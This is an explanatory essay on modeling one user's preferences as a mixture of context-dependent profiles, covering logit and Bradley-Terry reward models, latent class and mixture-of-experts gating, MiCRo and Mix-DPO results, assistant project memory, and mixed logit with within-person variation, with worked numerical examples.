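# Modeling a single user as a mixture of context-dependent preference profiles

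## Why one user can need more than one preference profile

Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices. For example, a chatbot shows two answers and the user clicks the one they prefer, or a travel app records whether a commuter took the bus or the car. The system uses these records to estimate the person's preferences, then favors options that score well on that estimate. It usually makes one estimate per person, or one for everybody. But the same person may want a long technical answer at work and a short friendly one at home, and a single estimate will fit at least one of those situations badly.

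Two fields have tools for answering this question. Economists and transport researchers have long modeled how people choose among a few separate options, such as car, bus or train. Machine-learning researchers who train large language models on human feedback use much the same equations, often under different names.

### How a choice model works

A choice model describes each option by its attributes. For a chatbot's answers, take two: detail and warmth. A person's *taste vector* is the list of weights that the person puts on the attributes, positive for what the person likes and negative for what the person dislikes. Multiply each weight by the amount of the attribute, add up the results, and you have the predictable part of the option's utility, V. The model then adds a random error:

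U = V + error, where V = (taste vector) · (attributes)

The person picks whichever option has the highest U. Economists call this a random utility model.

Early psychologists regarded individual choice as inherently random, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). McFadden instead treated the person as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. On his reading, the error contains everything that affected the choice and that the analyst did not record. If nobody recorded whether the user was at work or at home, the effect of the place ends up in the error, where it looks like noise.

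To get probabilities, the modeler has to choose a distribution for the errors. If they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer right tail, the chance of choosing option i takes the *logit* form:

P(i) = exp(V of i) / (sum of exp(V) over all the options)

Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits the formula to Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities alone. McFadden completed the link to utility in 1974 by showing that the formula holds only if the errors have this distribution.

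With two options the formula gets simpler. Option A wins when its lead in predictable utility exceeds whatever lead the errors give to B. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V of A − V of B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers usually use to train *reward models*, the models that score how good a chatbot's response is. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula. Developers then tune the language model to produce responses that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the preference formula as a binary logit model, which makes a reward model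 an estimated utility function.

Some reward models contain an explicit taste vector. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) compute a user's reward as a weighted sum of learned response features that all users share. The weights are specific to each user and form the taste vector.

Choices don't determine the zero point or the scale of utility. Adding ten to the utility of every option changes no choice probability, because only differences in utility matter. Doubling every weight in a taste vector has the same effect on choices as halving the spread of the errors, so a person with strong tastes and a person with little noise look alike in the data. The utilities below are therefore in units set by the size of the error.

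### The same user at work and at home

Suppose a user's taste vector over (detail, warmth) is (2, −1) at work and (−1, 1) at home. At work the user values detail and slightly dislikes warmth, while at home they value warmth and dislike detail. The system can give one of three answers: A is all detail, (1, 0); B is all warmth, (0, 1); and C is an equal mix, (0.5, 0.5).

At work, A has utility 2 and B has −1, so A leads by 3 and the two-option formula gives a probability of 0.953 that the user picks A. At home, A has utility −1 and B has 1, so A trails by 2 and the probability falls to 0.119.

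Now let the system keep a single profile. If the two contexts are equally common, the average of the two taste vectors is (0.5, 0). On that profile A scores 0.5, C scores 0.25 and B scores 0, so the system serves A every time. The user gets the following:

| What the system serves | Utility at work | Utility at home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Always B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
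| Always C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A at work, B at home | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the single profile, the user loses an average of 1.0 per occasion, two thirds of what was available. All of the loss occurs at home, where the user gets an answer that is 2 worse than B.

Utility is linear in the taste vector, so the average taste vector gives the correct average utility of each answer, and A is the best answer for a system that must serve the same one in every context. Serving the compromise is worse, and so is tossing a coin between A and B, which also yields 0.25. The loss comes entirely from choosing an answer before the context is known.

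Barreto and colleagues use a game to make the same point about different people. A player picks one of two responses, and then a randomly drawn user judges it. The player's best strategy is to pick the response most users prefer. If the player sees the user before choosing, the best expected reward is at least as high, because averaging the best outcome for each user never gives less than the best average outcome from a single response. The same inequality holds if the game draws one person's contexts instead of different users.

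The system's average loss depends on how often each context comes up. Always serving A loses 2 on each request from home, and always serving B loses 3 on each request from work. If only a tenth of requests come from home, always serving A loses just 0.2 on average. The loss from the better of these two fixed choices is largest when 40% of requests come from work, where both lose 1.2 on average. Variation in taste causes a loss only when it changes which available answer is best. If the home taste vector were (1, 0.5), the user would care less about detail at home than at work but would still prefer A in both places, so one profile would be enough.

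A reward model trained on this user's choices would not recover the averaged profile exactly, either. With equal contexts, the user picks A over B in 53.6% of comparisons, the mean of 0.953 and 0.119. A single Bradley-Terry model fits that share by giving A a utility lead of about 0.14, whereas the true average lead is 0.5. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so the strong preference for A at work raises the share choosing A by less than its size would suggest. This usually does no harm, but if the user is at work 45% of the time, the share choosing A drops to 49.4%. The trained model then ranks B first, even though A is still the best fixed answer, with an average utility of 0.35 against 0.10 for B.

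### Differences among people and differences within a person

Researchers distinguish *between-person* variation in taste, such as one user generally liking detail more than another does, from *within-person* variation, which is change in the same user's taste from one occasion to the next. We can represent both kinds by writing the taste vector on each occasion as the user's average plus a deviation for that occasion. The user in the example has an average of (0.5, 0), with a deviation of (1.5, −1) at work and (−1.5, 1) at home.

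Telling the two apart takes *panel data*, meaning records of several choices by each of several people. Suppose a log holds one choice between A and B from each of a thousand people, and 536 of them chose A. The log fits equally well whether half of these people always have the work tastes and half always have the home tastes, or everyone switches between the two like the example's user. If everyone chose again on an unrelated occasion, about 85% would repeat their earlier choice if each person's tastes were fixed, but only about 50% would if everyone switched.

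A person with one fixed taste vector who is nearly indifferent between A and B would also produce that second figure, repeating the choice about half the time. Repeated choices can therefore rule out stable differences among people without showing whether a user is switching between tastes or choosing noisily. A record of the context would help a great deal to distinguish the two, but ordinary preference logs often lack one.

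Most mixture models in both fields, which combine several taste vectors, were built to capture differences among people. Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018) note in *Bayesian Estimator for Logit Mixtures with Inter- and Intra-Consumer Heterogeneity* that research on taste has traditionally looked at variation across respondents. According to Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, the standard practice with panel data is to let tastes differ from person to person but hold them fixed across each person's choice occasions. This practice assumes that an individual's tastes are stable. Krueger and colleagues contrast this assumption with the view that people construct preferences at the moment of choice or discover them through experience.

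Work on reward models also mostly starts from differences between users. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of "human types", each with its own reward function. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a motivating case similar to the work-and-home example, but with two users. One prefers a formal response and the other a casual one, and a shared reward scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user.

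Some researchers describe preferences that vary within one person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user may want one response when casually exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for context-dependent preferences, describes a researcher who wants a paper to stress classical methods when writing with one collaborator and computational methods when writing with another. These cases are believable, but they provide little evidence of how common such switching is, since the users in CUPID are simulated and a language model wrote their conflicting preferences.

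Using a mixture model for one person's preferences on different occasions needs a separate argument, but the mathematics carries over easily from groups of people. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when comparisons come from a mixture of subpopulations with different rewards, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that a richer reward function cannot remove. The paper is about groups of annotators, but the proof does not require the groups to consist of different people. It also applies to one user who asks the same question at work and at home and prefers different answers in each place.

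In practice, the approach is harder to apply to one user's contexts than to different people. A system normally knows which person is choosing, and Barreto and colleagues need only an anonymous label for each rater, which they rightly call a small extra requirement. The matching label for a single user would identify the context of each choice, and the system may have to infer it from indirect clues. Without that label, the extra profiles add little. For example, two profiles with fixed equal weights predict a 0.536 probability of choosing A over B, the same as one well-fitted profile. A reward model does get some context from the prompt, which is part of its input. A request to debug a program suggests work, but a request to explain how a heat pump works could come from someone at work or at home.

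Splitting a user's data among several profiles also leaves less for each one. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, a reward model adapted well to a new user from 30 comparisons, but each simulated user had one fixed list of likes and dislikes. A user with two separate profiles would need to supply enough comparisons for both, unless the system can assume that the profiles have something in common.

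*Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) cites evidence that tastes vary more between people than within one person, but that allowing for variation within a person can still improve a model's fit. Becker and colleagues simulated choices by people whose tastes shifted between occasions, and found that a model with fixed personal tastes gave biased estimates and fitted the data worse. Allowing for such shifts also improved the fit on real GPS records of how people traveled. Choosing how to travel is different from choosing between chatbot answers, but it is a repeated everyday choice, so one might have expected each person's tastes to be stable.

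One way to model preferences that vary within a user is to give the user a few separate profiles, as in a latent class model, with a gate that weights them by context. Another is to let the taste vector shift continuously from occasion to occasion, as a mixed logit model allows. A third is to ask the user what they want whenever the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. A sceptic would reply that a single profile plus noise is enough, and can cite *On the usefulness of mixed logit models* (Krüger, Bierlaire and Daziano, 2020), which found that modeling within-person variation did not significantly improve predictions of choices, even where that variation was large.

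## The case for a few discrete profiles

If a user's tastes come in only a few forms, a system can keep a profile for each and learn which one applies on a given occasion. The *latent class model* does this with a small number of unobserved classes, each with its own taste vector. Economists normally use it for groups of people, such as commuters who care mostly about time and those who care mostly about money. Using it to describe one person's work and home tastes requires grouping the choices differently.

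### The latent class model and how to fit it

Sfeir, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component*, set out the standard version as two logit models joined together. A membership model takes a person's traits, such as age or car ownership, and computes the probability that the person belongs to each class. A choice model gives the probability of each choice for members of that class. For a person n who chooses on several occasions t,

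P(all choices of n) = sum over classes k of [ w(n, k) × product over t of P(choice t | class k) ]

where w(n, k) is the probability that person n belongs to class k.

Fitting the model means finding the taste vectors and membership weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If every record carried a class label, one could fit a separate logit to each class and be done. The labels are missing, so researchers commonly use *expectation-maximization*, which fills them in with probabilities and improves the guess in rounds:

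1. Start with some taste vectors and weights.
2. Compute the probability that each record came from each class, given the current values.
3. Refit each class's taste vector to all the records, counting each record in proportion to its probability of belonging to the class. Refit the weights in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

The work-and-home user makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Treat each choice as a separate record. The work profile gives the detailed answer A a probability of 0.953 over the warm answer B, and the home profile gives it 0.119. With equal weights, one choice of A puts this much probability on the work profile:

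0.953 / (0.953 + 0.119) = 0.889

One choice of B puts 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.881) = 0.051 on it.

Suppose the log contains five choices of A and five of B. The refitting step assigns 4.44 of the As and 0.26 of the Bs to the work profile, so A's lead in utility under that profile falls from 3 to about 2.9. Under the home profile, it goes from −2 to about −2.1. The weight on the work profile becomes the average of the ten probabilities, 0.47. With these values the model predicts A exactly half the time, as in the log, and further rounds of fitting don't change them.

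Other splits fit this log equally well, though. If the algorithm had started from leads of 1 and −1, it would have stayed there. Ten comparisons of the same two answers can't determine how far apart the profiles are, so the result depends on the starting point. Real data sets contain many different comparisons, which constrain the answer much more, but Sfeir and colleagues still warn that the algorithm is sensitive to its starting values and can miss the best solution. They ran each model many times from different starting values and checked how much the fit varied.

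### Classes of people and classes of occasions

The latent class formula multiplies the choice probabilities across occasions within each class. It therefore assumes that a person belongs to one class for the whole record, and only which class is uncertain. That is reasonable for a commuter who always cares about money, but wrong for a user who switches between classes.

Suppose the work and home profiles are the only two classes, and the user has chosen A five times and B five times. The work profile gives each pair of one A and one B a probability of 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045. The home profile gives it 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105, because it is less extreme. Over five such pairs, the ratio grows to about 68 to 1. With equal starting weights, the person-level model therefore assigns a 98.5% probability to the user being the home type and would serve warm answers everywhere, even though neither class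 describes this user. If the model then refits its classes to this user alone, both are fitted to the same five As and five Bs, so both give the two answers equal probability and the model loses the difference between work and home.

Assigning classes to occasions instead means swapping the order of the sum and the product:

P(all choices of n) = product over t of [ sum over classes k of w(k) × P(choice t | class k) ]

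Each choice can now come from a different profile. With the original two profiles and equal weights, the ten choices are about 147 times as probable as they are under the person-level model.

A single indifferent profile would still fit them at least as well, so the extra profile helps only when something indicates which profile applies. Suppose the five As all came at work and the five Bs all at home. A model that receives this context and uses the matching profile each time gives the whole record a probability of 0.42, more than 400 times the probability under either the indifferent profile or the occasion-level model without context.

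### Letting the context pick the profile

A gate brings this information in by replacing the fixed weights with a function of the context c:

P(A over B | c) = sum over k of w(k | c) × P(A over B | profile k)

w(k | c) = exp(g(k) · c) / sum over j of exp(g(j) · c)

Here g(k) is a list of learned numbers that link each feature of the context to profile k. The formula is the usual membership model with features of the context in place of the person's traits. It averages the profiles' choice probabilities, which is different from averaging their utilities.

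Suppose the gate's only input is whether the user's laptop is on the office network, and that it puts 0.9 on the work profile when it is. The model then predicts A with probability 0.87 in the office. If the user picks B there, perhaps while writing to a friend during lunch, the probability of the work profile drops from 0.9 to 0.33. During training, updated probabilities like this one can correct the gate so that it treats the office network as imperfect evidence of the work profile.

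Machine-learning researchers call this structure a *mixture of experts*, and it dates from 1991. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues) explained that a single neural network trained on different subtasks learns slowly because training on one subtask disturbs what it has learned for another. The paper used several small expert networks and a gating network that computes each expert's weight with the same exponential formula as above. If the experts are logit models, each with its own taste vector, the result is a latent class model whose weights depend on context.

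Jacobs and colleagues also explain why the training objective matters. Earlier systems compared the target with a weighted blend of the experts' outputs. Suppose the target is 0.5, one expert outputs 0, the other outputs 1, and the gate weights them equally. The blend equals the target, so training changes neither expert, though both are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert's own output against the target, which makes the experts compete for cases and specialize. The version that worked best for them minimizes the negative logarithm of the weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, which is also the objective for fitting a latent class model.

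"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the method on a small problem, recognizing four vowels spoken by 75 people. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data as ordinary networks of similar size, and all the systems reached the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. With four or eight experts available, all but two or three ended with weights of practically zero.

Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found on another vowel task that the gate's input strongly influenced how the system divided the work among its experts. By the same logic, a gate that receives only the time of day would tend to produce a daytime and an evening profile, even for a user whose tastes depend on the audience.

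A marketing study of beer drinkers suggests that the inputs should include the reasons for a choice as well as its setting. Yang, Allenby and Fennell (2002), in *Modeling Variation in Brand Preference*, surveyed 842 people in six American markets about which brands they preferred in different settings and what they wanted from a beer in each. Someone might choose one brand when drinking alone, another for a party and a third when dining out. Both the person and the setting had large effects on preference. But motivating conditions, meaning the reasons behind the choice, such as thirst or a wish to display refined taste, explained more of the variation than a simple interaction between person and setting did.

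Yang and colleagues concluded that marketers should study the "person-activity occasion" instead of the person. They allowed that an activity such as laundry, which people do in much the same surroundings every time, may not need this treatment. The study supports modeling preferences by occasion, but it gives less support to latent classes, because the settings were known and the model let tastes vary continuously around them. The study also counts against using the place alone as the gate's input, since people in the same setting had different motives. Even one user may want different things at the same desk on different afternoons.

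### Profiles that persist over time

People don't usually switch between work and home from one message to the next. A *hidden Markov model* uses this regularity. It treats each profile as an unobserved state and assumes that the user is in one state at a time, moving between states with fixed probabilities from one occasion to the next.

Suppose the user keeps the current profile with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. After one choice of A, the work profile has probability 0.889, as before. The possibility of a switch lowers this to 0.81 for the next occasion, and the model predicts a second A with probability 0.80. If the occasions were independent, the prediction would still be 0.54. A second A raises the probability of the work profile to 0.97. The system can thus infer a good deal about the current context from two choices, without any record of where the user was.

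The person-level and occasion-level models are special cases of this one. If the probability of staying in the same profile is 1, the user never changes profile. If it is 0.5 and there are two equally common profiles, the profile on each occasion is independent of the previous one.

Persistence slows the response to a real switch. If the user goes home after those two As and picks B, the model gives the work profile a probability of 0.28, compared with 0.05 for a model that treats each choice separately. The system would still switch to warm answers after one B, but a higher probability of staying in the same profile would delay the switch. A profile should be less likely to carry over after a gap of several hours between messages, so a practical version would let the switching probability depend on elapsed time as well as other clues.

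### MiCRo: several reward models and a gate

MiCRo, the system that Shen and colleagues built in 2025, applies these ideas to reward models for chatbots. It starts from an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, which stays frozen. On top of it, Shen and colleagues train several small scoring layers, called heads, each of which acts as a profile. A small network serves as the gate and turns the prompt into weights on the heads. For a prompt x, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the mixture:

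loss = − average of log [ sum over k of w(k | x) × P(chosen response beats rejected one | head k) ]

They then add 0.5 times the average of the sum over k of w(k | x) × log w(k | x). This *entropy term* is lowest when all the weights are equal, so it stops one head from getting most of the weight. It counters the tendency Jacobs and colleagues observed for most experts to drop out.

The prompt often doesn't reveal what the user wants, so a second stage retrains the gate with a statement of context attached to the prompt. The heads stay as they are. For each labeled comparison, the Hedge algorithm computes new target weights:

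new weight of head k ∝ old weight of head k × exp( log P(chosen response | head k) / τ )

The gate then learns to predict these targets from the prompt and the context. The parameter τ controls how sharply the weights respond. With τ = 1, the update is the assignment step of expectation-maximization, and a choice of A would again raise the work profile's weight from 0.5 to 0.889. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less for their main tests, which gives nearly all the weight from each example to a single head. At τ = 0.001, if one head gave the chosen response a probability of 0.60 and another gave it 0.59, equal starting weights would shift to about 20 million to one.

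They tested the system on two data sets of responses rated on several attributes. HelpSteer2 has five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, including scientific rigor and humor. For each attribute, the response with the higher rating became the "chosen" one, so the same pair could appear twice with opposite labels. The gate got 50 examples for each attribute, with contexts stated, or 250 in all for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR. The scores below are the average share of comparisons each method predicted correctly.

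| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| Several heads, fixed weights | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| MiCRo, gate with stated contexts | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| MiCRo's heads, reweighted using 16 labeled test examples per attribute | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| MiCRo's best head for each attribute | 0.811 | 0.921 |

The gain over one reward model is small on HelpSteer2 and large on RPR, but most of the RPR gain doesn't come from adapting to context, since a mixture with fixed weights already reaches 0.784 there. The single model also did unusually badly on RPR because it was trained on the contradictory labels. It scored 0.33 on scientific rigor, which is worse than guessing. When Shen and colleagues trained a single model on a large general preference data set instead, it scored 0.800 on the same RPR test, and MiCRo trained on that data scored 0.811. With HelpSteer2 as the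 training data, the scores were 0.775 and 0.813. Several profiles with a gate did better than a single model in these tests, but one to four percentage points is a better estimate of the advantage than sixteen.

The bottom rows of the table are more encouraging for discrete profiles. For nearly every attribute, at least one head predicted the preferences well. On RPR, the gate scored about ten points below the best heads because it weighted the heads incorrectly. That gap is somewhat inflated, since Shen and colleagues used the test results to pick the best heads. Sixteen labeled choices recovered most of those ten points. For a single user, this suggests that a few recent choices may identify the right profile better than a description of the situation, if the user's context hasn't changed since.

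Applying these results to one person's preferences at work and at home requires some caution, because the "users" were attribute labels and the contexts were explicit. A typical context in RPR was a request for a "technically accurate and detailed explanation." A user who writes that has already stated a preference, so the gate only has to translate it into weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real intent is often implicit in the conversation or in the user's behavior, and leave that case to future work.

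### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO: several chatbots and a gate

A mixture can consist of language models instead of reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) extends DPO to several experts, each of which writes responses in its own way. Training follows the same rounds as before. For each comparison, the system computes the probability that each expert's preferences produced it. It then updates each expert in proportion to that probability and adjusts the mixture weights.

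Mix-DPO uses the same expert weights for every prompt, setting each to that expert's average probability. MoE-DPO trains a gate to predict the probabilities from the prompt. Bohne and colleagues note that the gate could also take information about the user, and a developer could presumably add the user's context in the same way. They mention hidden Markov mixtures as a possible extension but don't build one.

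Their tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the Mix-DPO test, three experts learned from comparisons of movie reviews, which the researchers had labeled for positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar. The mixture beat ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216) but lost on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). The evidence is thin for Bohne and colleagues' claim that the experts clearly specialized, because the average probabilities moved only from one third each to 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35.

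The three experts did write differently, and on each of the three measures the best single expert scored higher than the mixture. On informativeness, all three did. If the quality the user wanted had been known, picking the best expert for it would have worked better than combining all three.

MoE-DPO trained on movie and book reviews, starting with a gate that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart about 65% of the time. It raised the sentiment score from 0.603 to 0.639 on movies and from 0.648 to 0.734 on books. With the gate frozen, the score was almost the same on movies but lower on books, at 0.709. So even a mediocre gate helped, and training it further helped more on books. But the goal for both kinds of prompt was a positive review, so the experiment shows only that a gate can divide up subject matter, which is easier than deciding between conflicting preferences.

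### Separate memories in current assistants

AI companies already sell a simple discrete design in which the user chooses the profile, as the gate would in a mixture model. ChatGPT and Claude both let users group their chats into projects. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* suggests projects for school, work and personal matters. With OpenAI's optional project-only memory, chats inside a project can't refer to chats outside it, and vice versa. Someone who wants long technical answers at work can keep that preference in a work project without affecting a chat about dinner.

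Anthropic has moved from strict separation of project memory toward sharing. In the summer of 2026, it described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. By November, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude used the user's general memory inside a project by default and could use a project's memory in chats outside it. It still could not use one project's memory in another. Users who want full separation have to turn off a setting for the project.

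The newer default resembles a statistical compromise in which profiles share common information and keep the rest separate. Users don't have to repeat their name and job in every project, but a preference can leak from one context into another if the system stores it in the wrong place.

These memories hold written notes about the user, including communication preferences and working style, rather than numerical taste vectors. The software does not have to infer the context, because the user declares it by opening a project. The design fails when a user asks a personal question in the work project or never sets up projects.

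### Advantages and objections

Probably the biggest practical advantage of having only a few profiles is that people can inspect and correct them. A user can read "at work: more detail, less warmth" and edit it without changing the home profile. Anthropic already lets users view, edit and delete the topics that Claude remembers. Learned profiles are harder to read, since a MiCRo head is a long list of numbers, but developers can test what each one prefers. In the RPR experiment, one head picked the clearer response every time and the more creative one only a third of the time. Another picked the more creative response 90% of the time and the clearer one 28%. Shen and colleagues propose checking heads against safety data sets and switching off any that favor harmful responses, which wouldn't be possible with a single reward model because it has no separate heads.

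Discrete profiles also avoid compromise answers. A system that commits to one of the two profiles never gives the half-detailed, half-warm answer C, which is best in neither context.

It is harder to decide how many profiles a user needs. Sfeir and colleagues had this problem with about 7,800 London commuting trips by car or public transport. A standard model with two classes implied that travelers liked paying more for public transport. A three-class model fit better, but its fit varied so much between runs that the researchers rejected it, and they didn't try more classes because the estimates became too imprecise. Their own variant, which groups people by their traits more flexibly, reached four usable classes, but a single user usually supplies far fewer choices than this dataset contains.

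A developer can reply that it is safer to start with too many profiles and merge the duplicates. Shen and colleagues found that too few heads hurt accuracy, while extra heads did little harm and tended to receive low weights. They also found that extra heads made the gate harder to train, and they suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. In their RPR results, three of the ten heads favored clarity, rigor and accuracy, six favored creativity and humor, and one fell in between, so two or three profiles might have covered most of the variation. But these heads learned from thousands of comparisons, so starting with too many profiles works best if a developer learns the profiles from many users and then learns only the weights for each user.

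Small numbers of types also face a long-standing statistical objection. Allenby and Rossi report in *Hierarchical Bayes* that dozens of marketing studies have found that a continuous distribution represents differences in taste better than a discrete one, and that researchers often wrongly assert that a few homogeneous groups exist. Their evidence is about differences between people. One person's contexts could be more distinct from one another than the people in a market are, because a job and a family impose separate roles, but this is a conjecture.

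Some contexts will fall between the profiles, however many there are. For example, a user might write to a colleague who is also a close friend. Suppose the user's taste vector is then a mix, with a share s from the work profile and the rest from the home profile. Answer A is then better than B whenever s is above 0.4. A system that rounds to the nearest profile serves A when s is above 0.5, so it errs only when s is between 0.4 and 0.5. The user never loses more than 0.5 in utility, compared with 2 at home if the system always serves A. Two profiles can describe someone's tastes crudely and still lead to the right answer nearly all the time, as long as the system has only a few distinct answers to choose from.

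However, a chatbot can adjust detail and warmth by small degrees, and the calculation assumes that each extra unit of either is worth as much as the last. If a little warmth satisfies most of the user's wish for it, the best reply to the colleague who is also a friend may be the balanced answer C, which neither profile ranks first. A third profile for such cases would help, but the system would need enough of the user's choices in those cases to learn it.

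## The case for continuously varying preferences

A message to a colleague who is also a close friend calls for something between a work answer and a home answer, and a user may have many such cases. A system can let the taste vector take any value and learn how it changes between occasions, instead of adding a profile for each case. Economists do this with *mixed logit*, a logit model whose taste vector is drawn from a distribution, usually a continuous one.

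### From a list of types to a distribution

The simplest mixed logit lets tastes differ among people but keeps them fixed for each person. It treats person n's taste vector, β, as a draw from a mixing distribution with density f:

P(all choices of n) = ∫ [ product over t of P(choice t | β) ] f(β) dβ

This is the person-level latent class formula with an integral instead of a sum. Krueger and colleagues trace the usual version for panel data to Revelt and Train, who used it in 1998 to study households' choices of appliances. The product is inside the integral, so the same taste vector applies to all of a person's recorded choices.

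The person-level latent class model had to assign the user who picked A five times and B five times to either its work type or its home type, and it assigned them to home. A mixed logit can place the user anywhere between the two types, and would put A's lead over B near zero. This fits the user's choices better, but it describes someone who barely cares which answer they get, whereas this user has strong preferences both at work and at home.

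McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely, as Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) note in *MixDPO*. This flexibility comes from the mixing distribution, which can in principle have any shape. In practice, researchers usually assume a normal, uniform or triangular distribution, and *Nonparametric mixed logit model with market-level parameters estimated from market share data* (2023) notes that this causes problems when real tastes are distributed differently. More flexible versions exist, including one by Train that builds the distribution from step functions or splines.

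### A second layer for each occasion

To let one person's tastes vary, the model adds a deviation for each occasion:

β(n, t) = μ(n) + γ(n, t)

Here μ(n) is the person's average taste vector, drawn from a normal distribution across the population. The deviation γ(n, t) is drawn from a second normal distribution with mean zero and its own covariance matrix. Krueger and colleagues credit this two-layer model mainly to Hess and Rose (2009) and Hess and Train (2011).

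The covariance matrix shows how much each weight varies and which weights move together. In the running example, the deviations are (1.5, −1) at work and (−1.5, 1) at home. The weight on detail has a variance of 2.25, the weight on warmth has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5 because one rises when the other falls. A's lead over B is the first weight minus the second, so its variance is 2.25 + 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.25 and its standard deviation is 2.5. Ignoring the covariance would give a variance of only 3.25, which greatly underestimates how much this user's preferences vary.

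Estimating all these variances and covariances requires data. With ten attributes, each matrix has 55 separate entries, so the two layers have 110. To reduce this number, Aboutaleb et al. (2020), in *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models*, suggest either estimating matrices in which many covariances are zero or letting only some of the weights vary within a person.

The normal distribution also has the wrong shape for this user. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, it would put A's lead between −1 and 2 on about 45% of occasions, but the lead is always 3 or −2. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so it makes intermediate preferences the most common, even for a user who never has them.

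### Why two layers are costly to estimate

The likelihood of the two-layer model has one integral inside another:

P(all choices of n) = ∫ { product over t of [ ∫ P(choice t | μ + γ) f(γ) dγ ] } f(μ) dμ

Neither integral has an exact formula. *Maximum simulated likelihood* replaces each one with an average over random draws, then searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Krueger and colleagues used 200 draws of each person's mean and combined each with 200 draws of the deviation on each occasion. This requires 40,000 logit calculations per recorded choice, compared with 200 for a one-layer model. The search repeats these calculations each time it tries new parameter values.

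*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) estimates every taste vector along with the population's parameters. It starts from arbitrary values, then in each round updates the covariances, the population mean, each person's mean and finally the taste vector on each occasion. To update a taste vector, it proposes a small random change, which it is more likely to accept if the new vector better fits the recorded choice and the person's mean. After enough rounds, the values it has passed through approximate the *posterior distribution*, the range of values that remain plausible given the data and the prior assumptions. Krueger and colleagues ran two chains of 400,000 rounds each and discarded the first half of both.

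In *variational Bayes*, the researcher picks a simpler family of distributions and adjusts its parameters to fit the posterior as closely as possible. Krueger and colleagues chose a family in which a person's mean and deviations are independent of each other, so the draws no longer need to be nested.

They compared the methods on simulated choices among five options with four attributes, with a third of the variation in taste occurring within people. These are the average estimation times when the weights were only weakly correlated:

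| Method | 250 people, 8 choices each | 1,000 people, 16 choices each |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated likelihood, two layers | 24.6 minutes | 218.2 minutes |
| MCMC, two layers | 47.4 minutes | 203.8 minutes |
| Variational Bayes, two layers | 8.9 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| MCMC, one layer | 6.7 minutes | 26.0 minutes |

Across all settings, variational Bayes was 2.8 to 17.7 times faster than simulated likelihood and 4.6 to 15.1 times faster than MCMC, and it was usually no less accurate. In the smaller sample above, its error in estimating the within-person covariances was about a third of the other methods'. It was less accurate than both when the sample was large and the weights were strongly correlated, as they are for the work-and-home user.

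A chatbot developer could accept any of these times, since the population's parameters need estimating only occasionally. Between estimates, the system would only have to update each user's mean as new choices came in. But four attributes is very few for a chatbot, and the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of attributes.

### Random variation and variation tied to context

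The second layer describes how much a user's tastes vary, but not when. Each deviation is a fresh draw with mean zero, so before the next request the best guess of the deviation is zero. All the model can do with the variation is hedge its forecast. If A's lead has mean m and variance v, a common approximation gives

P(A over B) ≈ logistic( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

For the work-and-home user, m is 0.5. Without any deviations, the forecast would be 0.622. A variance of 6.25 lowers it to 0.57, and more variance would bring it closer to one half but never below. Estimating the second layer therefore makes a system that relies on this model less confident, but the system still serves A every time, including at home.

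Variation tied to an observed context moves the forecast. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*, by Łukawska, Jensen and Rodrigues, replaces the random deviation with a predictable one:

taste vector of person n on occasion t = taste vector of person n + shift(context on occasion t)

A small neural network computes the shift from a description of the context. In the running example, it would learn to add (1.5, −1) at work and (−1.5, 1) at home. A developer could also keep a random deviation for whatever the context doesn't explain. If the unexplained part of A's lead had a variance of 1, the forecast would be 0.93 at work and 0.16 at home.

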